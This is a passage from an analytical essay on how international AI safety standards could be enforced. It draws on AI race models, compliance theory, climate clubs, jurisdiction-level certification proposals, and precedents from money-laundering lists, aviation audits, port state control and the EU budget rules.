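A developer can also delay a European release or withhold the model altogether. Bradford's fourth condition, that consumers cannot move, holds in Europe but does not prevent this. Delay is a particular problem for the Brussels effect because a company that launches in America in March and in Europe in June can leave the tests that only Europe requires until after the American launch. If those tests then uncovered a problem, millions of people would already be using the model.

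Governments can cut off access too. Brookings reported that in 2026 the US government told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that dependence on American suppliers weakens European enforcement generally. Three American companies hold about 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market, and a government may hesitate to punish suppliers it cannot replace. But those suppliers also have a lot of European revenue to lose, so dependence alone doesn't determine which side has more leverage.

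Before the AI Act passed, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that companies would sell EU-compliant medical devices and some worker-management systems outside the EU, because separate versions would require different design choices early in development. They thought this was less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They thought the effect might also extend to general-purpose models, because a developer would want products built on its model to meet European requirements by default.

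There has since been some sign of influence. The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined almost 3,000 companies worldwide and found that nearly half of those citing the AI Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* American companies were the largest group of these non-EU companies. But a company may cite the Act only because it sells in Europe, and the figure doesn't show how companies treat customers elsewhere.

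Christoph expects documentation requirements to spread more readily than prohibitions. If the AI Office required every developer to report its tests in a common format, including which version it tested and how much access the evaluators had, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could use the same report. Companies would save money by preparing one report instead of five, and each regulator could still set its own threshold for acceptable risk. Christoph thinks this would appeal most to countries that import AI, since those with their own AI industries may prefer to develop domestic evaluators.

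### What outsiders can do with a common text

People who cannot fine anyone can still use a common standard. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care could compare its conduct with the standard. An insurer could charge more to cover a company that ignores it, and a customer could require compliance in a contract. Most of these uses have yet to happen in AI safety. But a common standard already helps later legislators, as it did when New York replaced its own AI law with a text close to California's.

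An agreement can matter politically even if it is not legally binding. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which included human rights provisions for Eastern Europe, was not binding. But Chayes and Chayes believe that human rights agreements helped bring about the revolutions of the 1980s there and in Latin America by legitimizing demands for change. The EU's deficit limits may also have influenced national budgets without leading to any fines.

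The best AI example is an assessment of the promises that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The eight commitments included testing models, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. They then searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had kept its promises.

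| | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest company (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Lowest company (Apple) | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The scores measure public evidence, so a zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and several signatories mostly do not develop models. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

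Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments for much of the uncertainty. The wording was often vague, the same promises applied to very different businesses, and nobody had arranged to monitor what companies did. They recommend specifying what evidence would show that each promise had been kept and requiring companies to publish a progress report, for example after six months.

The assessment partly supports the yardstick argument, because without a common text outsiders would have had no agreed basis for comparing the companies. But it cannot show that the commitments changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. Early signatories tended to score higher, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places. The commitments may have encouraged them, or the companies that already cared most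 about safety may have been the first to sign. The evidence also predates the state laws that turn some published safety promises into legal duties.

### When strict enforcement does harm

Another argument for leaving enforcement to each member is that the common rule may be wrong. If a rule forbids something useful and fairly safe, strict enforcement makes matters worse. In the AI race models by Han and colleagues, this happens in the lowest of the three ranges of risk. When unsafe developers work one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the models' default numbers give the following average payoffs per round, with one row for each range.

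| Risk of a setback | Both safe: each earns | Both unsafe: each earns | One of each: the unsafe one earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 62 | 122 |
| 50% | 51 | 39 | 76 |
| 90% | 51 | 8 | 15 |

When one developer is safe and the other is not, the safe one earns only 0.6, because its rival usually reaches the prize first. At a 50 per cent risk, both would do better if both were safe, but each can raise its earnings from 51 to 76 by cutting corners while the other stays safe, so punishment is worth having. At a 90 per cent risk, cutting corners against a safe rival brings only 15, so developers have little reason to try it. At a 20 per cent risk, punishing unsafe developers until they become safe reduces what each earns from 62 to 51, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

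A regulator would need to know which row applies. Han and colleagues doubt that it could, because people often learn how risky a technology is only after it has spread and become difficult to control. With the voluntary commitments in their later model, the regulator doesn't have to estimate the risk. Where the risk is low, developers who openly refuse to commit go unpunished. Where it is moderate, refusing brings no advantage, because careful developers act safely only with partners who have also committed and take risks against everyone else.

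However, "voluntary" has an unusual meaning here, since a developer that commits and then cheats still faces punishment. When that punishment is inefficient, some cheating persists. The White House commitments had no comparable penalty. The model therefore supports voluntary membership with enforced commitments, rather than a common standard that nobody enforces.

Badly designed rewards for enforcers can also weaken enforcement. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) extend the model to private regulators that governments license to check AI companies. The companies can see how thorough their regulator is before deciding whether to be safe. If the government pays regulators only for catching violations, a regulator thorough enough to deter them earns nothing, so it has no reason to stay thorough. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the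 money when they miss violations they should have caught. A shared AI enforcer judged by the number of fines it issued could face a similar problem.

National enforcement at least limits the damage from a bad rule. If one enforcer misjudges the risk for ten members, all ten are affected by the mistake, whereas ten separate enforcers may disagree and learn from one another's results. This gives a government that honestly doubts the rule a good reason to hold back from enforcing it. It does little to excuse a government that enforces loosely to attract business, and it is a much weaker reason when the harm would cross borders, because one member's experiment then puts the others at risk.

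### Whether high compliance only reflects easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made the main reply to Chayes and Chayes in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* They gave the name "managerial school" to scholars who treat breaches as problems to manage rather than offences to punish. Their own position became known as the enforcement school. They accept that most states comply with most treaties and that penalties are rare, but argue that governments mainly sign treaties that require little of them.

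They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that has not. The orchestras in both districts make about the same small number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has not considered that her own orchestras may have switched to easier music.

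Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to reduce them. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. If each country punishes cheating by returning to high tariffs, the punishment must last two periods to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Likewise, in the ten-member example, a standard that cost each member only 1 to enforce would need no penalty.

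Some historical evidence supports Downs and colleagues. The SALT II arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the reduction in ozone-damaging emissions came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, where commitments did become much deeper, enforcement became stronger too. Under the old trade agreement, the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members used authorised sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

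Some breaches are also hard to blame on vague wording or a lack of capacity. After the naval treaty of the early 1920s, Japan built one warship that was 95 per cent heavier than it had announced. Rich countries that belonged to fisheries agreements could have afforded to monitor their fleets, but saw little point when other countries were likely to ignore the rules.

Chayes and Chayes anticipated part of this criticism. They regard an easy agreement as a sensible first step, because members can tighten it as they gain experience. The first ozone convention, in 1985, required no specific cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added a 50 per cent cut two years later, and by 1990 the members had agreed to phase the chemicals out. Chayes and Chayes also point out that sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and often ineffective, so members may rarely impose the penalties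 a treaty provides for. They would keep coercion for flagrant cases. Downs and colleagues concede that technology, prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But they caution against relying on these forces, because governments don't know how to produce them on demand.

Both schools cite the control of oil pollution from tankers as support for their view. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge, but hardly anyone could check what a captain did at sea. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, to keep it from mixing with oil. Inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, and compliance came close to 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes credit the clearer, more easily checked rule. Downs and colleagues add that ports could detain a ship without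 the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, since a violation was easy to spot and could lead to an expensive detention.

Most AI commitments so far are relatively easy to meet. Developers write their own safety frameworks under the American state laws, so high compliance with those frameworks may partly reflect modest promises. The EU's high-risk rules are more demanding, and governments postponed them before they took effect. Downs and colleagues' argument suggests that trouble would come once the rules became burdensome. But the EU's stated reasons for the delay, missing technical standards and unprepared authorities, are the ones Chayes and Chayes would expect.

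The next deadline, in December 2027, should help show which explanation is right. If the standards and inspectors are in place by then and governments enforce the rules, the delay will look like it was caused by a lack of capacity. If governments have the standards and inspectors but still postpone the rules or ignore breaches, lack of capacity will no longer be a convincing excuse.

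## The case for members enforcing through market access

A third view is that members can discipline one another without a central enforcer with the power to fine governments, because each controls access to its own market. They can adopt market-access conditions, rules that admit another jurisdiction's products, services or firms only if that jurisdiction meets the standard. A country that enforced AI rules loosely would then lose customers abroad, and that loss might outweigh what it gained by doing so.

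Economists worked out most of the theory for environmental treaties, where countries also benefit from one another's efforts and no authority can make them contribute.

### How many countries cooperate without the threat of exclusion

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found that a treaty can often achieve little if no third party enforces it. Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) gives a simpler version of the argument. Countries first decide whether to sign. The signatories then decide together whether to take the costly action, while the others decide separately and always free ride. Membership is stable when no signatory would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

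Suppose strictness costs a country c and each strict country gives every country a benefit of d. The signatories gain from being strict only if there are more than c/d of them, and the stable number of signatories is the smallest whole number above c/d. In the ten-member example, where the cost is 6 and the benefit is 1, that number is seven, and each of the seven nets 1. If one leaves, the other six would only break even, so they stop being strict and the one that left gets 0. An eighth country would get 2 by joining but gets 7 by staying out, so three countries free ride permanently.

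Changing the cost in the example shows Barrett's most discouraging result:

| Cost of strictness | Stable number of signatories | Total gain if all ten were strict | Total gain actually reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 80 | 24 |
| 6 | 7 | 40 | 28 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

More countries cooperate when they have less to gain from it. If strict standards cost little compared with their benefits, three of the ten countries will keep them without the others, and the other seven can leave the work to those three. If the standards cost a lot by comparison, the agreement is worth having only when all ten take part, so no country can leave without destroying it.

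Barrett used the model to examine the dispute between Chayes and Chayes, who think governments mostly keep their promises, and Downs and colleagues, who think the promises are mostly easy to keep. In the model, agreements would be no larger even if every signatory kept its word, because governments could still decline to sign. Conversely, a threat that stops countries from leaving also stops them from cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left. But the model assumes that all countries can see what the others do. A member of an AI agreement can be lax without telling the others, whereas a country that leaves has to announce it.

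Other models predict even smaller groups. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, 2006) found that with more than four countries, the only stable agreement has two, three or four signatories. In models like this, countries choose how much to cut pollution rather than whether to cut it. If one country leaves the agreement, the others cut only a little less, so it still gets most of the benefit.

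The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals attracted nearly every country. Barrett points out that it restricted trade between members and non-members, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate change did not. He also thinks the ozone problem was unusually easy, because the benefits of a ban were so large that each industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The harder part was persuading poorer countries to join and preventing production from moving to countries outside the agreement. Trade restrictions helped keep production from moving, and there is a similar worry that AI companies will move to members with lax enforcement.

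### A club with a tariff around it

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed a climate agreement based on exclusion. Members would keep a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries that did not. To see whether countries would join, Nordhaus modelled 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff.

With no tariff, not one region joined. Even a simulation that started with the industrial countries bound by Kyoto fell apart. With tariffs, the result depended on how much the club asked of its members:

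| Carbon price per ton | Result |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | Every region joins at tariffs of about 2 per cent or more |
| $50 | The club achieves over 90 per cent of the possible gains at tariffs of 5 per cent or more |
| $100 | Some regions stay out even at 10 per cent, the highest tariff tried |

If the other high-income countries have joined a club with a carbon price of $25 and no tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4 per cent tariff on outsiders, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining. Most of that gain comes from the tariffs it would charge the remaining outsiders, so the gain would shrink as they joined.

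The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of membership rises steeply with that price while the cost of exclusion stays the same. Likewise, the threat of exclusion might persuade a government to enforce an easy AI safety requirement, such as publishing test results, but not one that delayed its leading company's products by six months.

A broad penalty also works much better than a narrow one. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) compared Nordhaus's club with border taxes based on the carbon emitted in making each import. They calculated that the best border taxes would achieve 3.4 per cent of the emissions reduction from an ideal worldwide carbon price, while the club would achieve 33 to 68 per cent, depending on whether it began with the EU alone, the EU and the United States, or those two and China. In each case every country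 ended up complying, so none had to pay the penalty. A border tax affects only the goods that cross the border, whereas a club threatens all of a country's trade. For AI, this suggests that refusing one unsafe product will do less to change a government's behaviour than threatening everything its AI companies sell.

Nordhaus assumes that a government that joins will meet its obligations. The club therefore solves the problem of countries that stay out, but it does not solve the problem of lax members unless somebody checks their compliance.

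### Excluding one of the ten

In the ten-member example, a member gains 5 by turning lax, or 6 if its light checks also attract business. Suppose access to the other nine markets is worth 8 to it, and laxity leads to exclusion three times in four. Its expected loss is 0.75 × 8 = 6, which cancels the gain. In general, laxity stops paying once

qA ≥ c − b + g,

where q is the chance of exclusion and A is the value of access. The right-hand side is the gain from laxity, as in the earlier formula for fines.

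| Value of access to the lax member | Chance of exclusion needed to cancel a gain of 6 |
|---|---|
| 24 | 25% |
| 12 | 50% |
| 8 | 75% |
| 6 | 100% |
| 2 | Even certain exclusion is too weak |

A fine can in principle be made large enough to compensate for a small chance of being caught, but exclusion can cost a member no more than its access is worth. If monitors miss half of all lax members, exclusion can deter only those that value access at 12 or more.

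The threat of losing market access can't deter a member that values that access at 2. Such a member might export almost no AI, or have a home market so large that its companies barely need foreign customers. The other members could pay it instead. *Climate clubs and carbon border adjustments*, a research summary, describes redistribution as the price of keeping countries in a club when they would otherwise gain too little from it. Nordhaus is wary of such payments because members can argue over them endlessly. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can propose taking 110 each and leaving the third 80, and any new division can be challenged in the same way.

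Exclusion has a clear advantage over a fine because it also works on countries that have not signed. Under the enforcer described earlier, which had power only over signatories, a tenth country did best by staying out. It received 9 from the nine strict members, minus the 2 in trust that only signatories enjoy, for a net of 7. If it also lost market access worth 8, it would end up with −1, while joining and being strict would still bring it 4. Members can also easily tell who has not joined.

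The threat is weak at first, though. If the nine other markets are equally valuable, each is worth about 0.9 to the lax member. If it were certain to be excluded from six of them, it would lose 5.3, which is less than it gains. Deterring it would take certain exclusion from seven markets, or a three-in-four chance of exclusion from all nine. A small founding group may therefore have to include some of the largest markets.

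### Certifying countries rather than companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed plan for applying this to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or individual AI systems.

Governments would first agree on minimum standards for civilian AI. As an example, Trager and colleagues suggest that countries license the development of any model trained with more than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the three American state laws. Countries would also license the companies that train large models and the operators of large data centres.

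Each country's own regulator would issue licences, inspect companies and punish violations. The international organisation would audit the regulator, checking whether the country had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them, and probably also whether the system achieved a set of defined results. A country with good laws but no inspectors should fail the audit. A small country without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to inspect companies on its behalf, but would still have to impose the penalties itself.

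Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export AI models and the inputs needed to make them, such as specialised chips. Each member would impose these restrictions under its own law, since the organisation would have no power to do so.

This last step creates a new free-riding problem, because every member would like the others to bear the cost of excluding a partner. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a member that kept buying from an uncertified country would lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments would have to organise to avoid it. But if one of the largest markets left, others might follow, and the agreement could shrink back to a voluntary version or collapse.

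Leaving inspections to national regulators helps protect companies' secrets. Inspectors at the most advanced companies could learn things that would be very valuable to rivals, and governments fear that an international body would leak them. A national regulator can keep most of this information within the country. But the organisation would then have to judge each regulator largely by what that regulator chose to show it, which would make lax enforcement easier to hide.

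Supply chains would also be hard to trace. Customs officers can see where a ship is registered, but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a part of its engine. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further. A ban limited to AI services and the models behind them would be easier to apply, but it would threaten less of a country's trade.

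*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers a similar organisation and lists getting countries to take part as one of its main challenges. Trager and colleagues think market access can solve this problem, and they cite three existing systems as evidence.

### Money laundering, aircraft and ships

These systems differ in whom they judge and what they withhold:

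| | Who is judged | Who checks | What a failure can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money laundering | Countries | Assessors from other countries | Foreign investment and easy dealings with foreign banks |
| Aviation | National aviation regulators | The UN's aviation agency and some large countries | Routes into those countries |
| Shipping | Ships, and the countries that register them | Inspectors in the ports they visit | Days in port, or entry to it |

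The Financial Action Task Force has 40 recommendations on how countries should prevent money laundering and the financing of terrorism. In its mutual evaluations, experts from other countries check a country's laws against the recommendations. They also judge how well its authorities apply those laws, based on 11 intended outcomes. A country with serious weaknesses may go on the grey list, where it agrees to a plan to fix them and faces closer monitoring. The Task Force puts the worst cases on a blacklist and asks its members to take stronger measures against them.

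Grey-listing carries no fine and hurts a country mainly because foreign banks scrutinize customers from there more closely or stop dealing with them. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of national output on average. Their data covered emerging and developing countries, so the effect on a rich country could be different. Countries often have other problems when they are listed, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the list. An earlier study of blacklisting by Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro found no consistent effect on international bank flows. Some people may even prefer to move money to a country with a reputation for asking few questions.

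Laws have improved. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But the Task Force's own 2022 report found that about half of the countries had the laws needed to identify the real owners of companies, and only 9 per cent applied them effectively. The threat of listing seems to have been much better at getting governments to adopt the standard than at getting them to enforce it, even though the evaluations test both.

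Aviation comes closer to a direct test of lax enforcement. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines, airports and air traffic services, and publishes the results. ICAO can't ground airlines, but individual countries use its standards to decide whose aircraft to admit. The US Federal Aviation Administration itself assesses other countries' regulators, rather than their airlines. If a regulator falls short, its country's airlines cannot start or add flights to the United States.

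The US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but couldn't open new ones, while their American competitors still could. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023. One case can't show how often this happens, but access to the American market was valuable to Mexico, and the requirements for regaining the rating were clear. Help can matter too. After ICAO found serious problems in the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

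Trager and colleagues also note that accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Better engines, navigation and training would have reduced accidents anyway, so the figures are weak evidence that audits or bans made flying safer.

Shipowners have long practiced regulatory arbitrage. They can register a vessel in almost any country, and that country, the flag state, is responsible for the vessel's safety. Some countries attract owners with low fees and light supervision. In response, the countries where ships call inspect them too, a practice known as port state control. In 1982 a group of European governments signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, under which they inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until its owner repairs it. The group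 also ranks flag states on white, grey and black lists according to how often it detains their ships. Ships with poorly ranked flags face more inspections, and repeated detentions can get a ship banned from the region.

A registry's reputation therefore affects what it can charge. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two of the largest registries for foreign owners, spent years on the white list. Owners who don't need access to strict ports can still choose worse flags. Since 2022, many of the old tankers that carry Russian oil have moved to registries such as Gabon's. These tankers serve less demanding buyers, so their owners gain very little from access to European ports.

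Port inspectors don't have to trust the country where a ship is registered, because they can inspect the ship themselves. An importing country could similarly test an AI model before allowing it to be sold, but it would need enough access from the developer, and evaluators are scarce. Testing also wouldn't prevent harms that a model causes in a country where it isn't sold.

A 2022 review of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which Trager and colleagues cite, gives some support to penalties of this kind. It found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, and that those linked to trade and finance had done best. However, many of the successful treaties were themselves about trade or finance, so adding a trade penalty to a safety agreement may not work as well.

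### When the lax member is too important to exclude

Critics of such lists say that powerful countries escape them. In its 2016 evaluation, the Financial Action Task Force found that the United States did not comply with the recommendation on identifying the real owners of companies. Yet the United States has never been on the grey list, while several much poorer countries have.

The Task Force has listed some of its own members, including Iceland in 2019, Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. In 2024 it changed its criteria to focus on members, high-income countries and countries with large financial sectors, and to give the least developed countries more time. The American aviation agency downgraded India in 2014 and Mexico later. So wealth or size alone doesn't protect a country. But none of these cases involved excluding the country at the centre of the system, and AI has at least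 one such country. American companies supply much of the world's most advanced AI and most of Europe's cloud computing. When AI executives addressed the G7 in June 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed "a U.S.-led standards body", according to Brookings. Such a body seems very unlikely to withdraw the American certificate.

Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the organisation's board for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. That might persuade those countries to join, but it would also help them block an unfavourable report. Smaller penalties are probably more realistic. Members could refuse a leading country's new products while still allowing existing ones, as in aviation, or they could impose additional checks on its products, as ports do with ships registered in poorly ranked countries.

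### What exclusion costs the others

Shutting out a country's products deprives buyers of things they want. Nordhaus argues that a tariff avoids this problem because a large market can gain from imposing a small one. Foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers, and the government collects the revenue. In his model, a 1 per cent American tariff on Chinese goods raises American income by 0.1 per cent. This argument doesn't apply to a ban, which raises no revenue and removes the product from the market.

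Suppose each of the other nine members loses 1 a year because of the lax member's laxity and would lose another 0.5 a year by excluding it. Exclusion is worthwhile if it soon makes the member strict again. If that took one year, each would lose an extra 0.5 and then avoid losing 1 every year after. If access is worth too little to change the member's behaviour, they lose 1.5 a year instead of 1, and the lax member can expect them to give up. Eichner and Pethig (2015) found a similar range of results in a model of climate agreements where signatories threaten free riders with an embargo. Depending on how countries differed, the threat could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases an embargo would have held the agreement together, but the threat wasn't credible. Payments among the signatories sometimes made it credible.

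The excluded country may also retaliate. *Boon or Bane?*, a study of trade sanctions in environmental agreements, points out that most earlier work assumed outsiders could not. Nordhaus's work assumes this too, since his proposed treaty would prohibit retaliation. A small country facing nine closed markets can do little in response, but a country that makes the chips or models the others depend on can do a great deal. The threat of exclusion is therefore least reliable against the countries it is most needed for.

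### Whether trade law allows it

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to discriminate arbitrarily among one another's goods and services. Trager and colleagues think AI restrictions could still be lawful. The main trade agreements make exceptions for measures needed to protect life or health and for measures a government considers necessary for its essential security. The rules on technical barriers also favour measures based on international standards, which the proposed organisation would supply.

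A restriction based on health or safety would probably have to pass a necessity test. Judges would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the restriction serves it and how much it limits trade, and ask whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. A ban on untested models that could help someone make a weapon seems easier to defend than a ban on furniture from a factory that used an uncertified scheduling tool.

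Nordhaus would amend trade law to permit his tariff and forbid retaliation, rather than rely on exceptions. The tariff would cover all of a country's goods, however cleanly it made them, and he thinks that fitting it into existing law would damage its legitimacy. He also warns against using the method for every worthy cause. A narrow restriction is easier to justify legally, but Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's results suggest that it takes a broad threat to change governments' behaviour.

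Trade law may also be less of an obstacle than it looks. The WTO's appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019, so a government that loses a case can stall the ruling by filing an appeal that nobody can hear. That makes it easier for a government to impose an unlawful ban and for the other side to retaliate unlawfully.

Within the EU, members have much less freedom to exclude one another's products, because those that comply with the AI Act can circulate throughout the single market. A national authority that finds an AI system dangerous can restrict it at home, but if another government or the Commission objects, the Commission decides. France could use this procedure against a faulty recruitment tool from a country with lax inspectors, but it could not turn away every recruitment tool from that country. It would have to investigate them one by one and pay for the checks that the other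 government had skipped.

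## How the EU's budget rules were enforced, 1997 to 2026

The Stability and Growth Pact has a much longer record than any AI safety standard. Since 1997 it has been through two deep recessions, four major revisions and many breaches. People who expect lax countries to benefit can cite the fines that were never imposed. Those who think common rules help anyway can cite the deficits that fell, and those who favour exclusion can cite the years before the euro began, when a country that missed the limits risked having to stay out of the currency.

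### Two limits and a six-step procedure

The Pact limits a government's yearly deficit to 3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) and its debt to 60 per cent. Both limits date from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which set the conditions for joining the euro.

The Pact's limits on deficits (3 per cent of GDP) and debt (60 per cent) are connected. If a government borrows a share d of GDP every year and the economy grows at a rate g, including inflation, its debt eventually settles at about d/g of GDP. In the Pact's early years growth averaged around 5 per cent, so a steady deficit of 3 per cent implied a debt of about 0.03/0.05, or 60 per cent. A government that kept to the deficit limit would eventually meet the debt limit too, and officials paid little attention to the debt limit. With growth of 3 per cent, however, the same deficit leads to a debt of about 100 per cent.

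Germany worried that countries would relax once they had the euro, and at its urging governments agreed the Pact in 1997. Its main instrument is the excessive deficit procedure, which has six main steps:

1. The Commission reports on a country that has exceeded a limit or looks likely to.
2. The Council of finance ministers decides whether the country has an excessive deficit.
3. The Council recommends a correction. It gives the government a few months to act and usually a year or more to bring the deficit down.
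4. If the government does too little, the Council can find that it has taken "no effective action".
5. If the country uses the euro, the Council can then give it formal notice to make specific cuts by a new deadline.
6. If the government ignores the notice, the Council can fine it.

The minister from the country concerned does not vote. A government can end the procedure at any stage by correcting its deficit. Countries outside the euro do not face fines, but the EU can suspend some of the funds it pays them, as it can for euro members.

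Until 2011 a country could reach the fourth step without paying anything. A reform that year added an earlier fine for euro countries, and later changes made both this fine and the existing one much smaller. The earlier fine is now capped at 0.02 per cent of GDP, according to Valdis Dombrovskis, the European commissioner for the economy (The Sofia Globe, *Dombrovskis*, 2026).

| | Fine after a finding of no effective action | Fine after a government ignores formal notice |
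|---|---|---|
| 1997 rules | None | A deposit of 0.2% of GDP plus a tenth of the excess over 3%, up to 0.5% a year, which becomes a fine after two years |
| 2011 rules | 0.2% of GDP | 0.2% of GDP plus a tenth of the excess over 3%, up to 0.5% |
| Rules in November 2026 | Up to 0.02% of GDP | Up to 0.05% of GDP every six months |

Under the 2011 rules, a country with a GDP of €100 billion and a deficit of 5 per cent of GDP would have faced a final fine of 0.2 + (5 − 3)/10 = 0.4 per cent of GDP, or €400 million. Now it would pay at most €50 million every six months.

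### Ministers put France and Germany on hold

The Council avoided confronting a large country from the start. Early in 2002 the Commission wanted to send Germany a formal warning that its deficit was nearing the limit, but ministers declined to issue it. By the following year Germany and France were in the excessive deficit procedure, with deficits of around 4 per cent of GDP.

In the autumn of 2003 the Commission concluded that neither France nor Germany had done enough to reduce its deficit. It recommended that the Council say so and give both countries formal notice, the last step before sanctions. On 25 November the recommendations failed to win the necessary majority. The ministers instead adopted their own conclusions, which put the procedures against both countries on hold and accepted their promises to bring their deficits below 3 per cent of GDP in 2005. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands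 and Spain objected.

The Commission took the Council to the European Court of Justice, which ruled in July 2004. The Court annulled the conclusions because the ministers had, in effect, rewritten their recommendations to the two countries without a proposal from the Commission. It did not annul the failed votes, because the treaty let ministers choose whether to adopt the Commission's recommendations, and a vote that fell short produced no decision to strike down. A minority of governments could therefore still stop a case, but the Council could not replace the official procedure with its own.

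The Commission did not restart the two cases. It accepted 2005 as the deadline in practice, because the dispute had used up most of the time available to meet an earlier one. Germany missed that date as well, and the Council gave it formal notice in March 2006. Germany's deficit fell below 3 per cent that year, helped by a recovering economy, and the Council closed both procedures in 2007.

Governments also changed the rules. Critics of the original Pact made the serious argument that it could deepen recessions. In a recession, tax revenue falls and unemployment benefits cost more, so a deficit grows even if the government changes nothing. If the government then cuts spending to get back under 3 per cent, it makes the recession worse. The 2005 reform put more weight on the deficit a country would have in normal economic conditions. It also let the Council consider more mitigating factors,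 and let it set a new deadline instead of moving to the next step when an unexpected downturn had kept a government from meeting the old one.

That made the rules more sensible and harder to apply. Anyone can check whether a deficit is above 3 per cent, but economists disagree about what a country's deficit would be in a normal year, and they often revise their estimates long afterwards.

### Automatic fines that ministers could still avoid

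In 2007 more than 80 per cent of member states met both the deficit limit and the debt limit, largely because a boom had raised their revenues. After the financial crisis of 2008, deficits rose so far that 24 of the 27 member states were in the excessive deficit procedure at the same time.

A package of six laws, in force from December 2011, was meant to fix this. It added a limit on the growth of government spending, which a boom doesn't make look better in the same way. It also made the neglected debt limit specific by requiring a country over 60 per cent to reduce the excess by an average of a twentieth a year. A government with debt of 120 per cent would have to cut it by about 3 percentage points in the first year.

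The package also changed how ministers voted on fines. Once the Council had found that a euro country had taken no effective action, the Commission would recommend a fine of 0.2 per cent of GDP, which would take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers voted it down within ten days. A country would now need a large majority on its side to avoid a fine, whereas a minority had been enough to protect France and Germany in 2003. However, the Council's finding of no effective action still needed a majority in favour. In a separate treaty that took effect in 2013, euro governments promised to support the Commission's recommendations in deficit cases unless most of those governments were opposed.

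Two more laws followed in 2013. Euro countries now send their draft budgets to the Commission every October, before their parliaments vote, and the Commission can ask for a new draft. It first did so in 2018, when Italy planned a deficit of 2.4 per cent of GDP despite a very large debt. After two months of argument and a rise in Italy's borrowing costs, the government lowered the target to 2.04 per cent, and the Commission dropped its threat to open a procedure.

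Hungary was the first country to come close to losing money. It had been in the procedure since it joined the EU in 2004, but the Council could not fine it because it does not use the euro. In March 2012 ministers voted to suspend €495 million of development funds that Hungary was due to receive in 2013. Hungary adopted further savings, and the Council lifted the suspension in June, before it took effect. The Council closed the procedure a year later. As The Brussels Times' *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (2026) reports, no member state has actually been fined or lost funds in this procedure.

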